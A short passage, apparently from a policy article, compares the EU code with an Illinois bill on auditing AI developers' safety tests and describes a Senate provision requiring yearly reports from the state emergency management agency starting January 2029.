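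The EU code already comes close to this. In Illinois, an auditor could check such a test only if the developer's own framework promised one. The Senate's version of the bill requires the state's emergency management agency to report each year from January 2029 and recommend any changes to the law. The agency should have the first audits by then.
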